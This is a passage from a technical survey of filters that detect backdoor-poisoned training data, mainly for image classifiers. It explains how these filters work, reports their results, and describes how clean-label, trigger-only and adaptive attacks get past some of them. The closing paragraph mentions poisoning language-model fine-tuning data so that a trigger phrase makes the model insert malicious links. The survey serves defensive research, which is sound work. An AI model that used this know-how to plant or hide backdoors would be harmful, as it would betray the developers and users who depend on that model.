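In this example of five images, A is a horse and B is a frog, both with a red square and the label "airplane", while C, D and E are real airplanes. Each number is how much training on the column's image raises the margin on the row's image. The diagonal is set to 0 to leave out each image's effect on itself.

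| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **E** | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Suppose the defender is looking for a group of two.

- **A and B:** each receives an average of (0 + 6)/2 = 3 from the pair and 0 from the other three images. The strength is 3.
- **C and D:** each receives (0 + 4)/2 = 2 from the pair and (0 + 0 + 4)/3 = 1.33 from the others. The strength is 0.67.
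- **C and E:** C again scores 0.67. E receives (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5 from the pair but 9 from the others, so it scores −4.5. The average is −1.92.

All the other pairs score below −1.9, so the poisoned pair is the strongest. Without the subtraction, a search for the largest total would have picked C and E, because the two weights between them add up to 13 and those between A and B add up to only 12. But every image helps with E, so the help it gets from C doesn't suggest anything special about that pair.

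### What the guarantee needs

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the strongest group of p samples is exactly the set of poisoned ones if both assumptions hold and the trigger's lead is large compared with the datamodels' errors. Averaged over the p samples, the lead has to exceed

2K√r · n^(1/4),

where n is the size of the dataset and K is a constant that the proof doesn't specify. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/4) is about 15.

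The guarantee also requires the defender to know p and to find the group with the highest strength. Finding this group is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A commercial solver needed several days for a simplified version of the problem.

So in practice the filter uses a greedy search. It starts from a random group and repeatedly swaps one member for one outsider, choosing the swap that raises the strength most, until no swap raises it. In the example, a search that starts from A and C replaces C with B and finds the poison. But a search that starts from D and E moves to C and D and stops there, because every further swap lowers the strength. Of the ten possible starting pairs, seven lead to A and B and three lead to C and D.

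Khaddaj and colleagues therefore run 1,000 searches for each of ten group sizes from 10 to 5,120. Trying a range of sizes also means they don't need to know p. They split one point equally among the members of each finished group, and a sample's suspicion score is its total over all the searches. With one search from each starting pair, A and B would score 3.5 each, C and D 1.5, and E nothing. The guarantee doesn't cover these scores, so the evidence for them is experimental.

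### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

The experiments used 100,000 models for each of eight attacks. All were ResNet-9, a small network that trains quickly. The four dirty-label attacks combined two kinds of trigger with two poisoning rates. Two of the clean-label attacks distorted the poisoned images before adding the trigger, to make the real object harder for the network to recognise. The other two only added the trigger.

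The filter removed the top 10% of the ranking, or 20% in experiment 2, before retraining. The table gives accuracy on triggered images in per cent. The comparison includes ISPL, which uses the effect-on-the-model assumption, and three geometric filters. (There are no SPECTRE results for experiments 2 and 4.)

| Experiment | No filter | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
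|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dirty-label, 1.5% | 19.90 | 19.68 | 20.17 | 30.99 | 86.15 | 85.06 |
| 2. Dirty-label, 5% | 12.92 | 12.93 | – | 13.63 | 85.82 | 83.13 |
| 3. Dirty-label, 1.5% | 49.57 | 48.85 | 45.32 | 78.22 | 85.57 | 84.11 |
| 4. Dirty-label, 5% | 10.67 | 10.82 | – | 13.33 | 85.18 | 83.72 |
| 5. Clean-label, distorted, 1.5% | 75.58 | 82.83 | 80.65 | 85.41 | 85.89 | 83.72 |
| 6. Clean-label, distorted, 5% | 41.89 | 51.05 | 51.18 | 85.60 | 86.11 | 84.79 |
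| 7. Clean-label, trigger only, 5% | 71.68 | 73.28 | 76.97 | 82.70 | 82.31 | 84.02 |
| 8. Clean-label, trigger only, 10% | 52.08 | 56.78 | 52.27 | 71.93 | 71.27 | 84.66 |

The strongest-feature filter is the only one that stayed above 83% in every experiment. ISPL did slightly better in the first six but much worse in the last.

Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points with the strongest-feature filter and by less than one point with ISPL. Much of this difference is probably because the strongest-feature filter discards a fixed 10% of the training images. Experiment 1 had only 750 poisoned images, so at least 4,250 of the 5,000 discarded images were clean.

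The group also tested the assumption separately from the search. Using datamodels and the true list of poisoned samples, they checked whether those samples had the highest feature strength. The AUROC was at least 97% in seven of the eight experiments. The actual suspicion scores, which don't use that list, had AUROCs between 74.4% and 95.5%. Most of the ranking errors therefore seem to come from the search, and a better search might let the defender remove fewer clean samples.

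### When there is too much poison to measure

The exception was experiment 2, where the AUROC for feature strength was only 60.9%. The attack poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 images, and nearly all of the random training halves contained between about 1,180 and 1,320 of them. With that many, the models learned the trigger, so a few more examples made no difference. The curve g was flat at p/2, so the measured strength was close to zero even though the backdoor worked extremely well.

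Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on random subsets containing 30% of the data instead of 50%. A typical subset then contained about 750 poisoned images, the trigger's effect was still growing, and the AUROC rose to 99.34%.

They could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender would see only a weak result, which could also mean that the data is clean. To rule out saturation, the defender would have to try several subset sizes and train a new collection of models for each.

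### Groups that don't help the rest

*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) introduces ISPL, which treats a group of training samples as suspect if training on it doesn't help the model with the rest of the data. For example, if horses with red squares are labelled "airplane", training on either those images or ordinary aeroplanes doesn't help the model assign that label to the other group.

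Jin and colleagues measure compatibility between sets of training data with what they call self-expansion. Let E(S) be the average error on a set S after training on a random part of S, such as a quarter, since a network trained on all of S could memorise it. Let E(S | T) be the average error on S after training on a random part of S and T combined. T is compatible with S if adding it doesn't raise the error, E(S | T) ≤ E(S), and incompatible if adding it doesn't lower the error, E(S | T) ≥ E(S).

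Suppose a set contains 80 clean samples and 20 poisoned ones. Trained separately, the two groups have errors of 10% and 5%. Trained together, they interfere, and their errors rise to 12% and 8%. The error of the mixed set is then

0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 8% = 11.2%.

Clean and poisoned samples each do better alone. Jin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If clean and poisoned samples are incompatible in every combination, the smallest set with the lowest possible self-expansion error is either all clean or all poisoned. A defender could then split the dataset into pure groups by repeatedly finding and removing this set.

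Testing every subset is impossible, so ISPL approximates the procedure. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. Train a model for a few epochs on a random quarter of the current subset, which at first is the whole dataset.
2. Compute the loss on every sample, which is low when the model gives the sample's label a high probability.
3. Keep the samples with the lowest loss as the new, smaller subset. Repeat until it holds about an eighth of the dataset.
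4. Set that group aside and start again on the remaining samples, until there are eight groups.
5. Do all of this three times, then train one model on each of the 24 groups. Each model votes on the label of every sample.

The filter keeps a sample if the most common vote matches its label. It also keeps samples whose loss is in the lower half for their class. The voting relies on most of the data being clean. Finally, the filter trains a new model on the kept samples and uses that model's predictions to recover clean samples it had wrongly rejected.

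Jin and colleagues tested 165 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate. After filtering, attack success was below 1% in 134 of them. (They count an attack as successful on an image only if the model also classifies that image correctly without the trigger.) This total slightly overstates the filter's effect, because attack success was already below 1% without a filter in 29 cases. Filtering brought it below 1% in 105 of the other 136.

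For small patches meant to make the model mistake one CIFAR-10 class for another, the filter succeeded in 22 of 24 cases, while activation clustering succeeded in 5. The filter did worse with larger semi-transparent patches, succeeding in 12 of 24 cases, and with heavy poisoning. In one case where an all-to-all attack poisoned a fifth of every class, the filter left 9,027 of the 10,000 poisoned images in the data, and the attack succeeded 88.5% of the time.

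Compatibility also depends on how the defender trains. Jin and colleagues tested a clean-label attack called Sleeper Agent. Before any filtering, its success rate averaged 49.1% with the attacker's training settings and 4.5% with Jin and colleagues' settings. When they filtered with their settings and then trained the final model with the attacker's, attack success averaged 14.1%, compared with 2.4% for training on clean data. Results varied a lot between runs, but a defender should probably use similar settings for filtering and for the final model.

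### Why clean-label poison is harder for ISPL

Clean-label poison can still help a model learn the ordinary task, which makes it compatible with the rest of its class. Models trained on clean aeroplanes will usually vote for the aeroplane label even when the image has a trigger in the corner, so ISPL is unlikely to remove it.

Jin and colleagues measured part of this effect. In the clean-label attacks, more poison made the model better at recognising clean images of the target class, aeroplanes. Overall accuracy on clean images still fell, because the attacks distorted the poisoned aeroplanes towards other classes, and the model began to mistake images of those classes for aeroplanes.

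This may explain the pattern in Khaddaj and colleagues' table. ISPL worked in experiments 5 and 6, where the distortion made the poisoned images less useful. In experiments 7 and 8 the attack added only the trigger, so the images remained good examples of their class, and ISPL left attack success at 9.9% and 26.1%. The strongest-feature filter reduced it to about 3.5% in both, because it looks for samples that help one another, whether or not they also help the rest of the class.

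When ISPL stopped a clean-label attack, it often missed most of the poisoned images. In one of Jin and colleagues' tests, 732 of 1,000 poisoned images stayed in the data, yet attack success fell from 68.0% to 0.4%. Perhaps the images it removed contributed most to the backdoor. A defender who then trained a different network on that dataset would be relying on the remaining 732 being harmless to that network too.

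### Poison is easy to learn

Two of ISPL's steps use the loss, and a simpler idea is to filter by loss alone. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss during training. In all nine cases, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. In six, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

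They argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that the network learns slowly makes a weaker backdoor or needs more poisoned samples. Two attacks that manipulate the network's internal features slowed the drop somewhat, but it was still faster for poisoned images than for clean ones.

Li and colleagues found that removing the samples with the lowest loss after a few epochs is not a sufficient defense. Loss drops quickly on poisoned samples on average, but some still have a high loss, so the filter misses them. Strong attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 of these. If the defender waits longer, many clean samples reach a low loss too.

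Filters that remove high-loss samples often keep the poisoned ones. Jin and colleagues tested one such method, iterative trimmed loss minimization, on small-patch attacks. It brought attack success below 1% in only 3 of 24 cases.

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) first widens the gap between clean and poisoned samples. If p(y) is the probability that the model gives to a sample's label, the usual loss is ℓ = −log p(y). In the first stage, ABL trains with

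sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, with γ = 0.5.

When a sample's loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. When the loss is below 0.5, meaning the model gives the sample's label a probability above about 61%, the sign flips and training raises the loss. The loss on clean samples tends to hover around 0.5, while the loss on poisoned samples drops so quickly that it falls below 0.5 anyway.

ABL then sets aside the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. In its second stage, it trains normally on the other 99% while raising the loss on the 1%, so that the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class.

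ABL is therefore only partly a filter. If 10% of the data is poisoned, at least 90% of the poisoned samples remain in the training set, and the defence depends on unlearning. In Zhao and Wressnegger's later tests on CIFAR-10 with the larger ResNet-18, ABL kept attack success below 7% for five of six attacks but left it at 55.8% for the warping trigger WaNet. Clean accuracy ranged from 79.4% to 93.3%, compared with about 94% without a defence. These results somewhat favour ABL because the researchers chose the best γ for each attack.

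### HARVEY: a model that knows mainly the backdoor

Zhao and Wressnegger's filter, HARVEY, also relies on poison being easy to learn. Unlike ABL, which tries to train a clean model despite the poison, HARVEY first trains a model that is good at the backdoor and bad at everything else. Samples that this model labels confidently are probably poisoned.

To rank and split samples, HARVEY uses the reverse cross-entropy loss, which for a sample with one label reduces to

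C · (1 − p(y)),

where C is a fixed constant. The loss runs from 0 to C, and HARVEY splits the dataset at C/2. This is the same as asking whether the model gives the sample's label a probability above one half.

The filter has four stages:

1. **First guess.** Train an ordinary model on all the data for 20 epochs. Treat the half of the samples with the lowest loss as suspected poison and the other half as presumed clean.
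2. **Learning the backdoor.** Start a new model and train it on the suspected poison. Then make it unlearn any presumed clean samples that it labels correctly. Use this model to split the whole dataset again, and pass the lowest-loss half of the new suspects to the next round. HARVEY does this for 20 rounds, with a few samples from every class in each so that no class disappears.
3. **Rescuing clean samples.** By the last round, the model is so biased towards the target class that it also fits real aeroplanes. HARVEY therefore takes the final suspects and checks them with the model from the first round, which separates real aeroplanes from poison better. Suspects with a high loss under that model go back to the clean set.
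4. **Final training.** Train a new model on the clean set and discard the rest.

The repetition in stage 2 works because the lowest-loss half of a poisoned dataset has a higher poisoning rate than the whole. If 10% of the data is poisoned and all the poison falls in that half, the rate doubles to 20%. A model trained on this half learns the backdoor more strongly relative to the ordinary task, so its next split separates poisoned samples from clean ones more accurately.

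Zhao and Wressnegger credit much of the filter's accuracy to the reverse loss. When they used the ordinary loss with a threshold of 5, clean accuracy fell from about 93% to between 84% and 90%. However, both losses depend only on p(y) and fall as it rises, so they rank samples in the same order. An ordinary loss of 5 corresponds to a probability of 0.7%, which is a very low bar for suspicion. A threshold of 0.69 would give the same split as HARVEY's. The advantage of the reverse loss may therefore be its obvious midpoint.

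### HARVEY's results and weak cases

The main tests covered six attacks. The five dirty-label attacks poisoned 10% of the training set, and the clean-label attack poisoned half of the target class on CIFAR-10 and all of it on Tiny ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, HARVEY found 98.5% to 100% of the poisoned images. Attack success was at most 1.2%, and clean accuracy stayed within about one point of the undefended model. On Tiny ImageNet, attack success was at most 0.5%. D-ST, the symmetry-based method that treats a fixed share of the data as clean, did much worse in the same tests. It isolated only 23.6% of the poison against WaNet on CIFAR-10 and left attack success at 99.7%.

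HARVEY's main weakness is the amount of clean data it discards on CIFAR-10. On average, about a third of the images it removed were clean. Against a small patch (BadNets), it found all 5,000 poisoned images but also removed about 4,000 clean ones, a false positive rate of 8.8%. With a smaller network and the WaNet attack, it removed about 5,000 clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, it removed only about 50 clean images against the same kind of patch attack.

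Clean accuracy falls further when more of the training data is poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 20%, it fell to between 89.6% and 92.1% on CIFAR-10, although attack success stayed below 2%.

The filter also assumes that no clean data is as easy to learn as the trigger. Zhao and Wressnegger tested an attack that violates this assumption by filling part of the dataset with copies of one clean image. HARVEY still kept attack success at 2.6% or less, but it discarded more clean data, and clean accuracy fell as low as 88.1%. Web collections often contain accidental duplicates, so a milder version of this problem could occur without an attacker.

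The only clean-label attack in these tests distorted the images before adding the trigger, so it is unclear how well HARVEY would work against the trigger-only attacks that got past ISPL. Those samples should be easy to learn, because the aeroplane and the trigger both predict the label, but many clean aeroplane images are also easy to learn.

### Computing costs and lost clean data

The strongest-feature filter needs by far the most computing resources. Each of the 100,000 models takes about 40 seconds to train, so one experiment takes about a day on 16 GPUs that each train three models at a time. The table of weights for CIFAR-10 has 2.5 billion entries, and this number grows with the square of the dataset's size.

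In Zhao and Wressnegger's measurements on CIFAR-10 with a single graphics processor, HARVEY took 0.95 hours, including the final training. Ordinary training took 0.52 hours, ABL 0.56 and D-ST 1.76. Judging by Jin and colleagues' settings, ISPL needs roughly as much computation as two or three ordinary training runs before the final one.

The filters also differ in the clean samples they are likely to discard. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because the model's accuracy on photographs of the breed rises quickly as more are added to the training data. Their filter could therefore treat the breed as a trigger and discard its photographs.

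ISPL is more likely to remove difficult samples, since it rejects those that most of its small models get wrong. These include blurred photographs, members of small subgroups and images mislabelled by accident, which the defender may want to remove anyway. In Jin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, ISPL typically removed about 3,700 clean images, and clean accuracy fell from about 93% to 91%.

HARVEY tends to remove easy samples, such as duplicates, very typical pictures and pictures with a natural shortcut like a photographer's watermark. Removing 4,000 clean images in the BadNets test lowered accuracy by only half a point, perhaps because the remaining data contained many similar pictures. But if a watermark appears on most of a class's images, HARVEY might discard most of that class.

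HARVEY lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.3 points on unpoisoned datasets. Zhao and Wressnegger don't report how many samples it removed from them, so a defender can't tell from these tests whether a large number of suspected samples indicates an attack.

All of these filters also compare the model's output with each sample's class label, so they can't be used on unlabelled data without modification. Researchers have developed other filters for unlabelled data, such as ASSET.

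## Data whose class labels are missing or suspect

Self-supervised learning trains a network on images without class labels. In a common version, the network receives two altered copies of each image, such as different crops, and learns to give them representations that are similar to each other and different from those of other images.

In a dirty-label attack, the network learns the trigger because of the false label. A network trained without labels is less likely to learn it, so its representations mostly reflect the content of the picture. A horse with a red square as its trigger then lies among other horses, but its label, "airplane", differs from theirs. This is latent separability again, except that the poisoned image is separated from the real airplanes by its horse content rather than by the trigger.

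### How a false label strengthens the trigger

Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022), in *Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, use a simple linear model to show what the false label does. The model gives each class c the score w_c · x, where x is the image and w_c is a list of weights. Let x be a clean horse image and Δ the change that the trigger makes to its pixels. If the model has learned to label the poisoned image "airplane" by a margin of at least m, then

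(w_plane − w_horse) · (x + Δ) ≥ m.

If it also labels the clean version "horse" by at least the same margin, then

(w_horse − w_plane) · x ≥ m.

Adding the two lines gives

(w_plane − w_horse) · Δ ≥ 2m.

The trigger alone has to shift the scores by at least 2m, with m needed to cancel the evidence for a horse and another m to reach the margin for an aeroplane. Without labels, the first condition no longer applies, and a small change to the pixels should barely affect the representation.

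### Comparing a label with its neighbours' labels

Wang and colleagues' filter works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset with SimCLR, a self-supervised method, ignoring the labels.
2. For each image, find the k images with the nearest representations and take their most common label.
3. Keep the image if that label matches its own, and reject it otherwise.
4. If the vote on a rejected image was clear enough, give the image the winning label and put it back.
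5. Train the final classifier on the result.

Suppose an image of a horse with a red square has the label "airplane". The filter rejects it because nine of its ten nearest neighbours have the label "horse" and only one has the label "airplane". If the threshold for relabelling is 80% of the neighbours, the image returns to the dataset with the label "horse". Training on it then teaches the final model to ignore the red square, which counteracts any poisoned images that the filter missed.

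The test would fail if poisoned horses clustered together. If six of the ten neighbours were also poisoned horses, "airplane" would win the vote. Wang and colleagues found that a large k worked better and set it to half the size of a class, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10. With 1,000 poisoned images in the dataset, at most 999 of those neighbours can be poisoned, so they can't outvote 1,501 clean horses.

In a CIFAR-10 test with 1,000 images poisoned by a small patch, the filter had a true positive rate of 96.8% and a false positive rate of 11.1%. A version that compares an image's average similarity to each class, instead of counting votes, had rates of 97.1% and 10.9%.

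The voting version left about 32 poisoned images in the data, enough for an attack success rate of 68.9% after retraining without step 4. Adding step 4 cut the rate to 4.2%. Relabelling without removing the other rejected images left it at 79.8%, so the defence needs both relabelling and removal.

Wang and colleagues also tested a faint checkerboard over the whole image, a semi-transparent patch and the warping trigger WaNet. Both versions of the filter kept attack success to at most 4.9%. Activation clustering, to which they had supplied the target class, left attack success at 100% for the checkerboard and 68.9% for WaNet. On handwritten digits, the new filter kept attack success to 9.3% or less in three attacks.

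The filter wrongly rejects roughly 5,400 clean images in CIFAR-10. On an unpoisoned copy of the dataset, filtering lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 91.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest first checking whether the dataset contains any poison and filtering only if it does.

They also tested an attack that violates the main assumption, because its poisoned images have representations close to those of the target class. After the voting filter and relabelling, attack success ranged from 9.1% for the smallest patch to 33.4% for the largest.

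### LABOR: asking a person to name the clusters

The voting filter uses the suspect labels to decide what each neighbourhood contains. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Just a little human intelligence feedback!*, ask a person instead. Their method, LABOR, has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the suspect data and its labels.
2. Sort the same data into clusters without using the labels, with as many clusters as there are classes.
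3. Have a person look at up to about 20 random samples from each cluster and name the cluster after the majority.
4. Remove every sample for which the classifier's prediction differs from the name of its cluster.

A few samples are enough to name a cluster. If a share p of its members belong to the main class, the probability that most of n random samples do is

P = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j), summed over every j greater than n/2,

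where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples from n. For p = 80%, P is 94.2% with five samples and 99.6% with fifteen. Naming the ten clusters of CIFAR-10 would therefore take about 150 images, while a dataset with 200 classes would take about 3,000.

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by a white square, LABOR reduced attack success from 99.7% to 11.7%, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. On recordings of spoken digits with a background noise as the trigger, attack success fell from 99.2% to 10.4%. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet with a different faint trigger in each image, attack success fell from 93.3% to 12.4%. Random guessing would give an attack success of about 10% with ten classes but only 0.5% with 200, so some of the backdoor probably survived in the ImageNet test.

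Luo and colleagues report how many samples LABOR removed but not how many of them were poisoned. The totals still put limits on the true and false positive rates:

| Test | Poisoned | Removed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, white square | 500 | 5,253 | False positive rate at least 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 5,000 | 4,732 | True positive rate at most 94.6% |
| ImageNet subset, faint trigger | 10,000 | 28,579 | False positive rate at least 20.6% |

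In other runs with the white square, LABOR removed 5,253 images when 500 were poisoned and 7,246 when 3,500 were poisoned. If it flagged the same share of poisoned images and the same share of clean ones across these runs, those shares were roughly 76% and 10%. It would then have left about 800 poisoned images in the run with 3,500, yet attack success fell to around 10%. That is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that about 32 remaining images kept a backdoor working, so the shares may well have varied between runs.

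The false alarms come mainly from imperfect clustering. Luo and colleagues' usual image-clustering method put 82.5% of CIFAR-10 images in the right cluster. When they switched to a method that was 75.6% accurate, LABOR removed about 600 more images in the white-square test.

### Clean-label poison and honest mistakes

Both filters detect a disagreement between an image's content and its label, which a clean-label attack doesn't create. If the attacker adds a pattern to an image of an aeroplane labelled "airplane", nine of its ten neighbours may have the same label, so the filter keeps it, however strong the trigger is. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that LABOR doesn't work on such attacks and recommend running a different filter, ASSET, alongside it.

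The filter can't distinguish an honest labelling error from dirty-label poison. If an annotator mislabels an ordinary horse as "airplane", the vote is again nine to one for "horse" and the filter rejects the image. Removing it probably helps the final model, but the rejection isn't evidence of an attack. The filters also reject correctly labelled images that resemble another class, such as a cat that the network places among dogs.

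### Poisoning data that has no class labels

*Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) explains that a well-chosen trigger can plant a backdoor even when the training data has no class labels for an attacker to falsify.

For example, the attacker might add a small patch to photographs of rottweilers. The patch and the dog appear together, so the network learns to associate them. Later, a developer trains a simple classifier on the network's representations, using clean labels. A photograph of a laptop with the patch has a representation like a rottweiler's, so the classifier labels it "rottweiler".

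Here the representation itself is corrupted, so a filter cannot rely on self-supervised training to ignore the trigger. The defender can still look for a small part of an image that has an unusually large effect on the network.

### PatchSearch: pasting a suspicious patch on other images

*Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) introduced a filter of this kind, PatchSearch, which needs no reference set. Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, describe its steps and ran it on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 127,000 training images:

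1. Train a network on the suspect images and sort their representations into 1,000 clusters.
2. In an image, find the region that most affects its cluster assignment and cut it out as a candidate trigger.
3. Paste the candidate onto 1,000 other images and count how many of them change cluster. This count is the image's poison score.
4. Score a couple of images from every cluster, drop the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeat until none are left. This takes about 8,000 images instead of all 127,000.
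5. Take the 20 highest-scoring images and paste their candidate patches onto random training images. Train a classifier to tell these pasted images from the originals, then remove every training image that it flags.

Suppose a candidate patch shows a dog's ear. Pasting it onto a photo of a laptop leaves the laptop recognisable, so perhaps 30 of the 1,000 images change cluster. If the patch contains the trigger, 600 might change cluster.

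PatchSearch assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the main object in the picture. It can't cut out and paste a faint pattern spread over the whole image. When run on a clean dataset, the filter still removed about 6,000 images, or 5%.

PoisonCAM, by Qian and colleagues, keeps most of this procedure but finds the candidate patch differently. It covers different parts of an image with 256 square masks, one at a time. If covering a region moves the image to another cluster, the region may contain the trigger. The transformation tests of symmetry filters look for a similar change in the model's answer. When the researchers poisoned half of the rottweiler photographs, 96% of PoisonCAM's top 100 candidates contained the trigger, compared with 3% for PatchSearch.

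The table gives averages over ten target classes. The false positive rates are approximate, calculated from the number of images that each filter removed.

| Poisoned share of ImageNet-100 | Filter | Images removed | True positive rate | False positive rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | – | – | – | 38.8% |
| | PatchSearch | 12,808 | 84.4% | 9.7% | 4.8% |
| | PoisonCAM | 1,571 | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
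| 1% | None | – | – | – | 50.4% |
| | PatchSearch | 10,741 | 99.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| | PoisonCAM | 2,215 | 99.1% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

PatchSearch's average at 0.5% hides some failures. With laptops as the target class, attack success was still 24.5%, compared with 2.4% after PoisonCAM.

PoisonCAM still assumes that the trigger is a patch, and its masks were 60 pixels wide while the triggers were 50. A real defender wouldn't know the trigger's size. Qian and colleagues found that varying the mask size between 40 and 80 pixels changed the filter's precision but had little effect on how much poison it found.

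### ASSET: pushing suspect and reference data in opposite directions

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) does not assume a particular trigger shape. It trains a separate detector network to respond differently to poisoned and clean images. This requires a reference set of clean images, 1,000 in the main tests, but they don't need class labels.

For unlabelled data, the detector uses the variance of its outputs. If it gives an image the scores f₁ to f_k, with an average of f̄, the loss is

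L = (1/k) Σ (f_i − f̄)².

Scores of 2, 2 and 2 give a loss of 0, while scores of 6, 0 and 0 give a loss of 8. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Lower the loss on a batch of reference images.
2. Raise the loss on a batch from the suspect dataset.

Clean images in the suspect dataset resemble the reference images, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Poisoned images have no counterpart in the reference set, so only the second step affects them strongly and they end up with a high loss.

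This basic version works poorly when little of the data is poisoned, because clean images dominate each batch in the second step. It also fails when the network learns the trigger slowly. After long training, the detector can memorise which images are in the reference set and raise the loss on everything else, whether clean or poisoned.

ASSET therefore selects likely poison from each suspect batch before raising the loss. It trains a small network to output 0 for reference images and 1 for suspect ones, using features from a model trained on the poisoned data. Clean images appear in both groups, so the small network can't classify them confidently. ASSET raises the loss only on the images that the network most confidently labels 1. After training, it uses an automatic threshold on the loss to choose which images to remove.

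To justify looking for such a detector, Pan and colleagues use a classical result. If clean and poisoned samples are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate for telling them apart is

½(1 − TV),

where TV is the total variation distance between their distributions. If poisoned samples never occur in clean data, TV is 1 and a perfect detector exists. But as Pichler and colleagues' theorem shows, a defender may still be unable to find it.

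### Earlier filters in three kinds of training

Pan and colleagues compared ASSET with seven earlier detectors in ordinary training, self-supervised training and transfer learning, where the defender starts from an existing model and trains it further on the suspect data. One of the seven, confusion training, mixes in clean images with random labels so that the model can't learn the ordinary task. Samples whose labels the model still fits are suspicious.

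Each pair of numbers gives the average true and false positive rates on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Detector | Ordinary training (7 attacks) | Self-supervised (3 attacks) | Transfer learning (4 attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 51.9 / 3.6 | 0.6 / 5.8 | 46.7 / 15.6 |
| SPECTRE | 68.2 / 3.1 | 1.1 / 5.7 | 70.4 / 11.3 |
| Beatrix | 70.4 / 1.5 | 25.7 / 6.1 | 58.5 / 14.5 |
| Activation clustering | 48.9 / 32.0 | 17.8 / 26.1 | 30.3 / 40.0 |
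| ABL | 60.4 / 3.2 | 10.7 / 5.5 | 54.7 / 14.5 |
| STRIP | 40.0 / 6.4 | – | 55.2 / 11.1 |
| Confusion training | 83.5 / 5.0 | – | 63.8 / 5.3 |
| ASSET | 95.8 / 1.5 | 95.0 / 0.5 | 97.2 / 0.5 |

(Pan and colleagues give SPECTRE's self-supervised average as 0.64%, but their three results for it average 1.1%.)

STRIP and confusion training need class labels, so they have no self-supervised results. The researchers had to adapt the other five detectors, for example by analysing all the images together instead of class by class. Two of the three self-supervised attacks barely worked, which left the detectors little to find. The third, which spreads a faint pattern over the image, did work. Beatrix found 73.4% of its poisoned images and ASSET found 97.4%.

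In transfer learning, the pretrained model already has useful features for the clean images. Pan and colleagues found that poisoned and clean samples overlapped more in that model's representations than in those of a network trained from scratch. A filter tested on networks trained from scratch may therefore work less well in transfer learning.

The hardest case in ordinary training was a clean-label attack with only 25 poisoned images. ASSET found 92% of them, Beatrix found 12%, and the other six earlier detectors found none. ASSET also worked across a wide range of poisoning rates, missing at most 17 poisoned images in tests of two dirty-label attacks that used between 25 and 25,000.

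These results depend on a good reference set. Pan and colleagues took theirs from the same dataset's test images, so it closely matched the clean training data. If a defender's reference images all came from one camera, clean images from other cameras might not benefit from the first training step and could end up with a high loss.

An attacker who knows how the detector works can also violate the assumption that poisoned images respond differently from clean ones. Against such attacks, ASSET's true positive rate ranged from 36.0% to 98.1%. When the attacker knew the method but not the network architecture, the rate was at least 83.4%, although one of the seven attacks caused a false positive rate of 47.1%.

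### Unlabelled data since 2023

Pan and colleagues wrote that no existing method was designed to find poison in unlabelled data, but PatchSearch and PoisonCAM appeared the same year. Their comparison also leaves out several later filters for labelled data, including FLARE and HARVEY, so its low scores apply only to methods available in early 2023.

*DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for unusually dense groups of representations, as FLARE does. During training, it measures the distance from each image's representation to its k-th nearest neighbour and treats the images with the shortest distances as candidates.

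To rule out dense groups of clean images, DIFT compares the candidates with ten verified clean images from each class. It keeps only candidates that lie far from every class and are selected repeatedly as training continues. These strict early steps miss some of the poison, so DIFT then adds images similar to the ones it kept.

DIFT next trains the network to spread the selected images' representations apart, then finishes training without those images. In tests with three self-supervised methods and 1% of the data poisoned by a faint pattern, attack success had ranged from 49.1% to 99.0% and fell to at most 5.3%. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 4.4 points. The spreading step matters because the network has already begun to learn the backdoor. Without this step, attack success in one CIFAR-10 test was still 86.4%.

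The reference set is small (100 images for CIFAR-10), but someone has to sort it by class. A defender with a large collection of unlabelled photographs may not know which classes it contains.

Attacks have also changed. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports a stronger attack on unlabelled data that also withstands common defences. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* describes another attack in which poisoned and clean images have similarly distributed representations, which would remove the dense groups that DIFT looks for. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) concerns attacks on clustering, which LABOR relies on to sort images by their true content.

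## Fine-tuning data for language and multimodal models

Developers adapt a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of what it should do. Each sample usually pairs an instruction with the answer the model should give. The data often comes from many contributors, and one of them could add samples that teach the model to insert a malicious link whenever a certain phrase appears.

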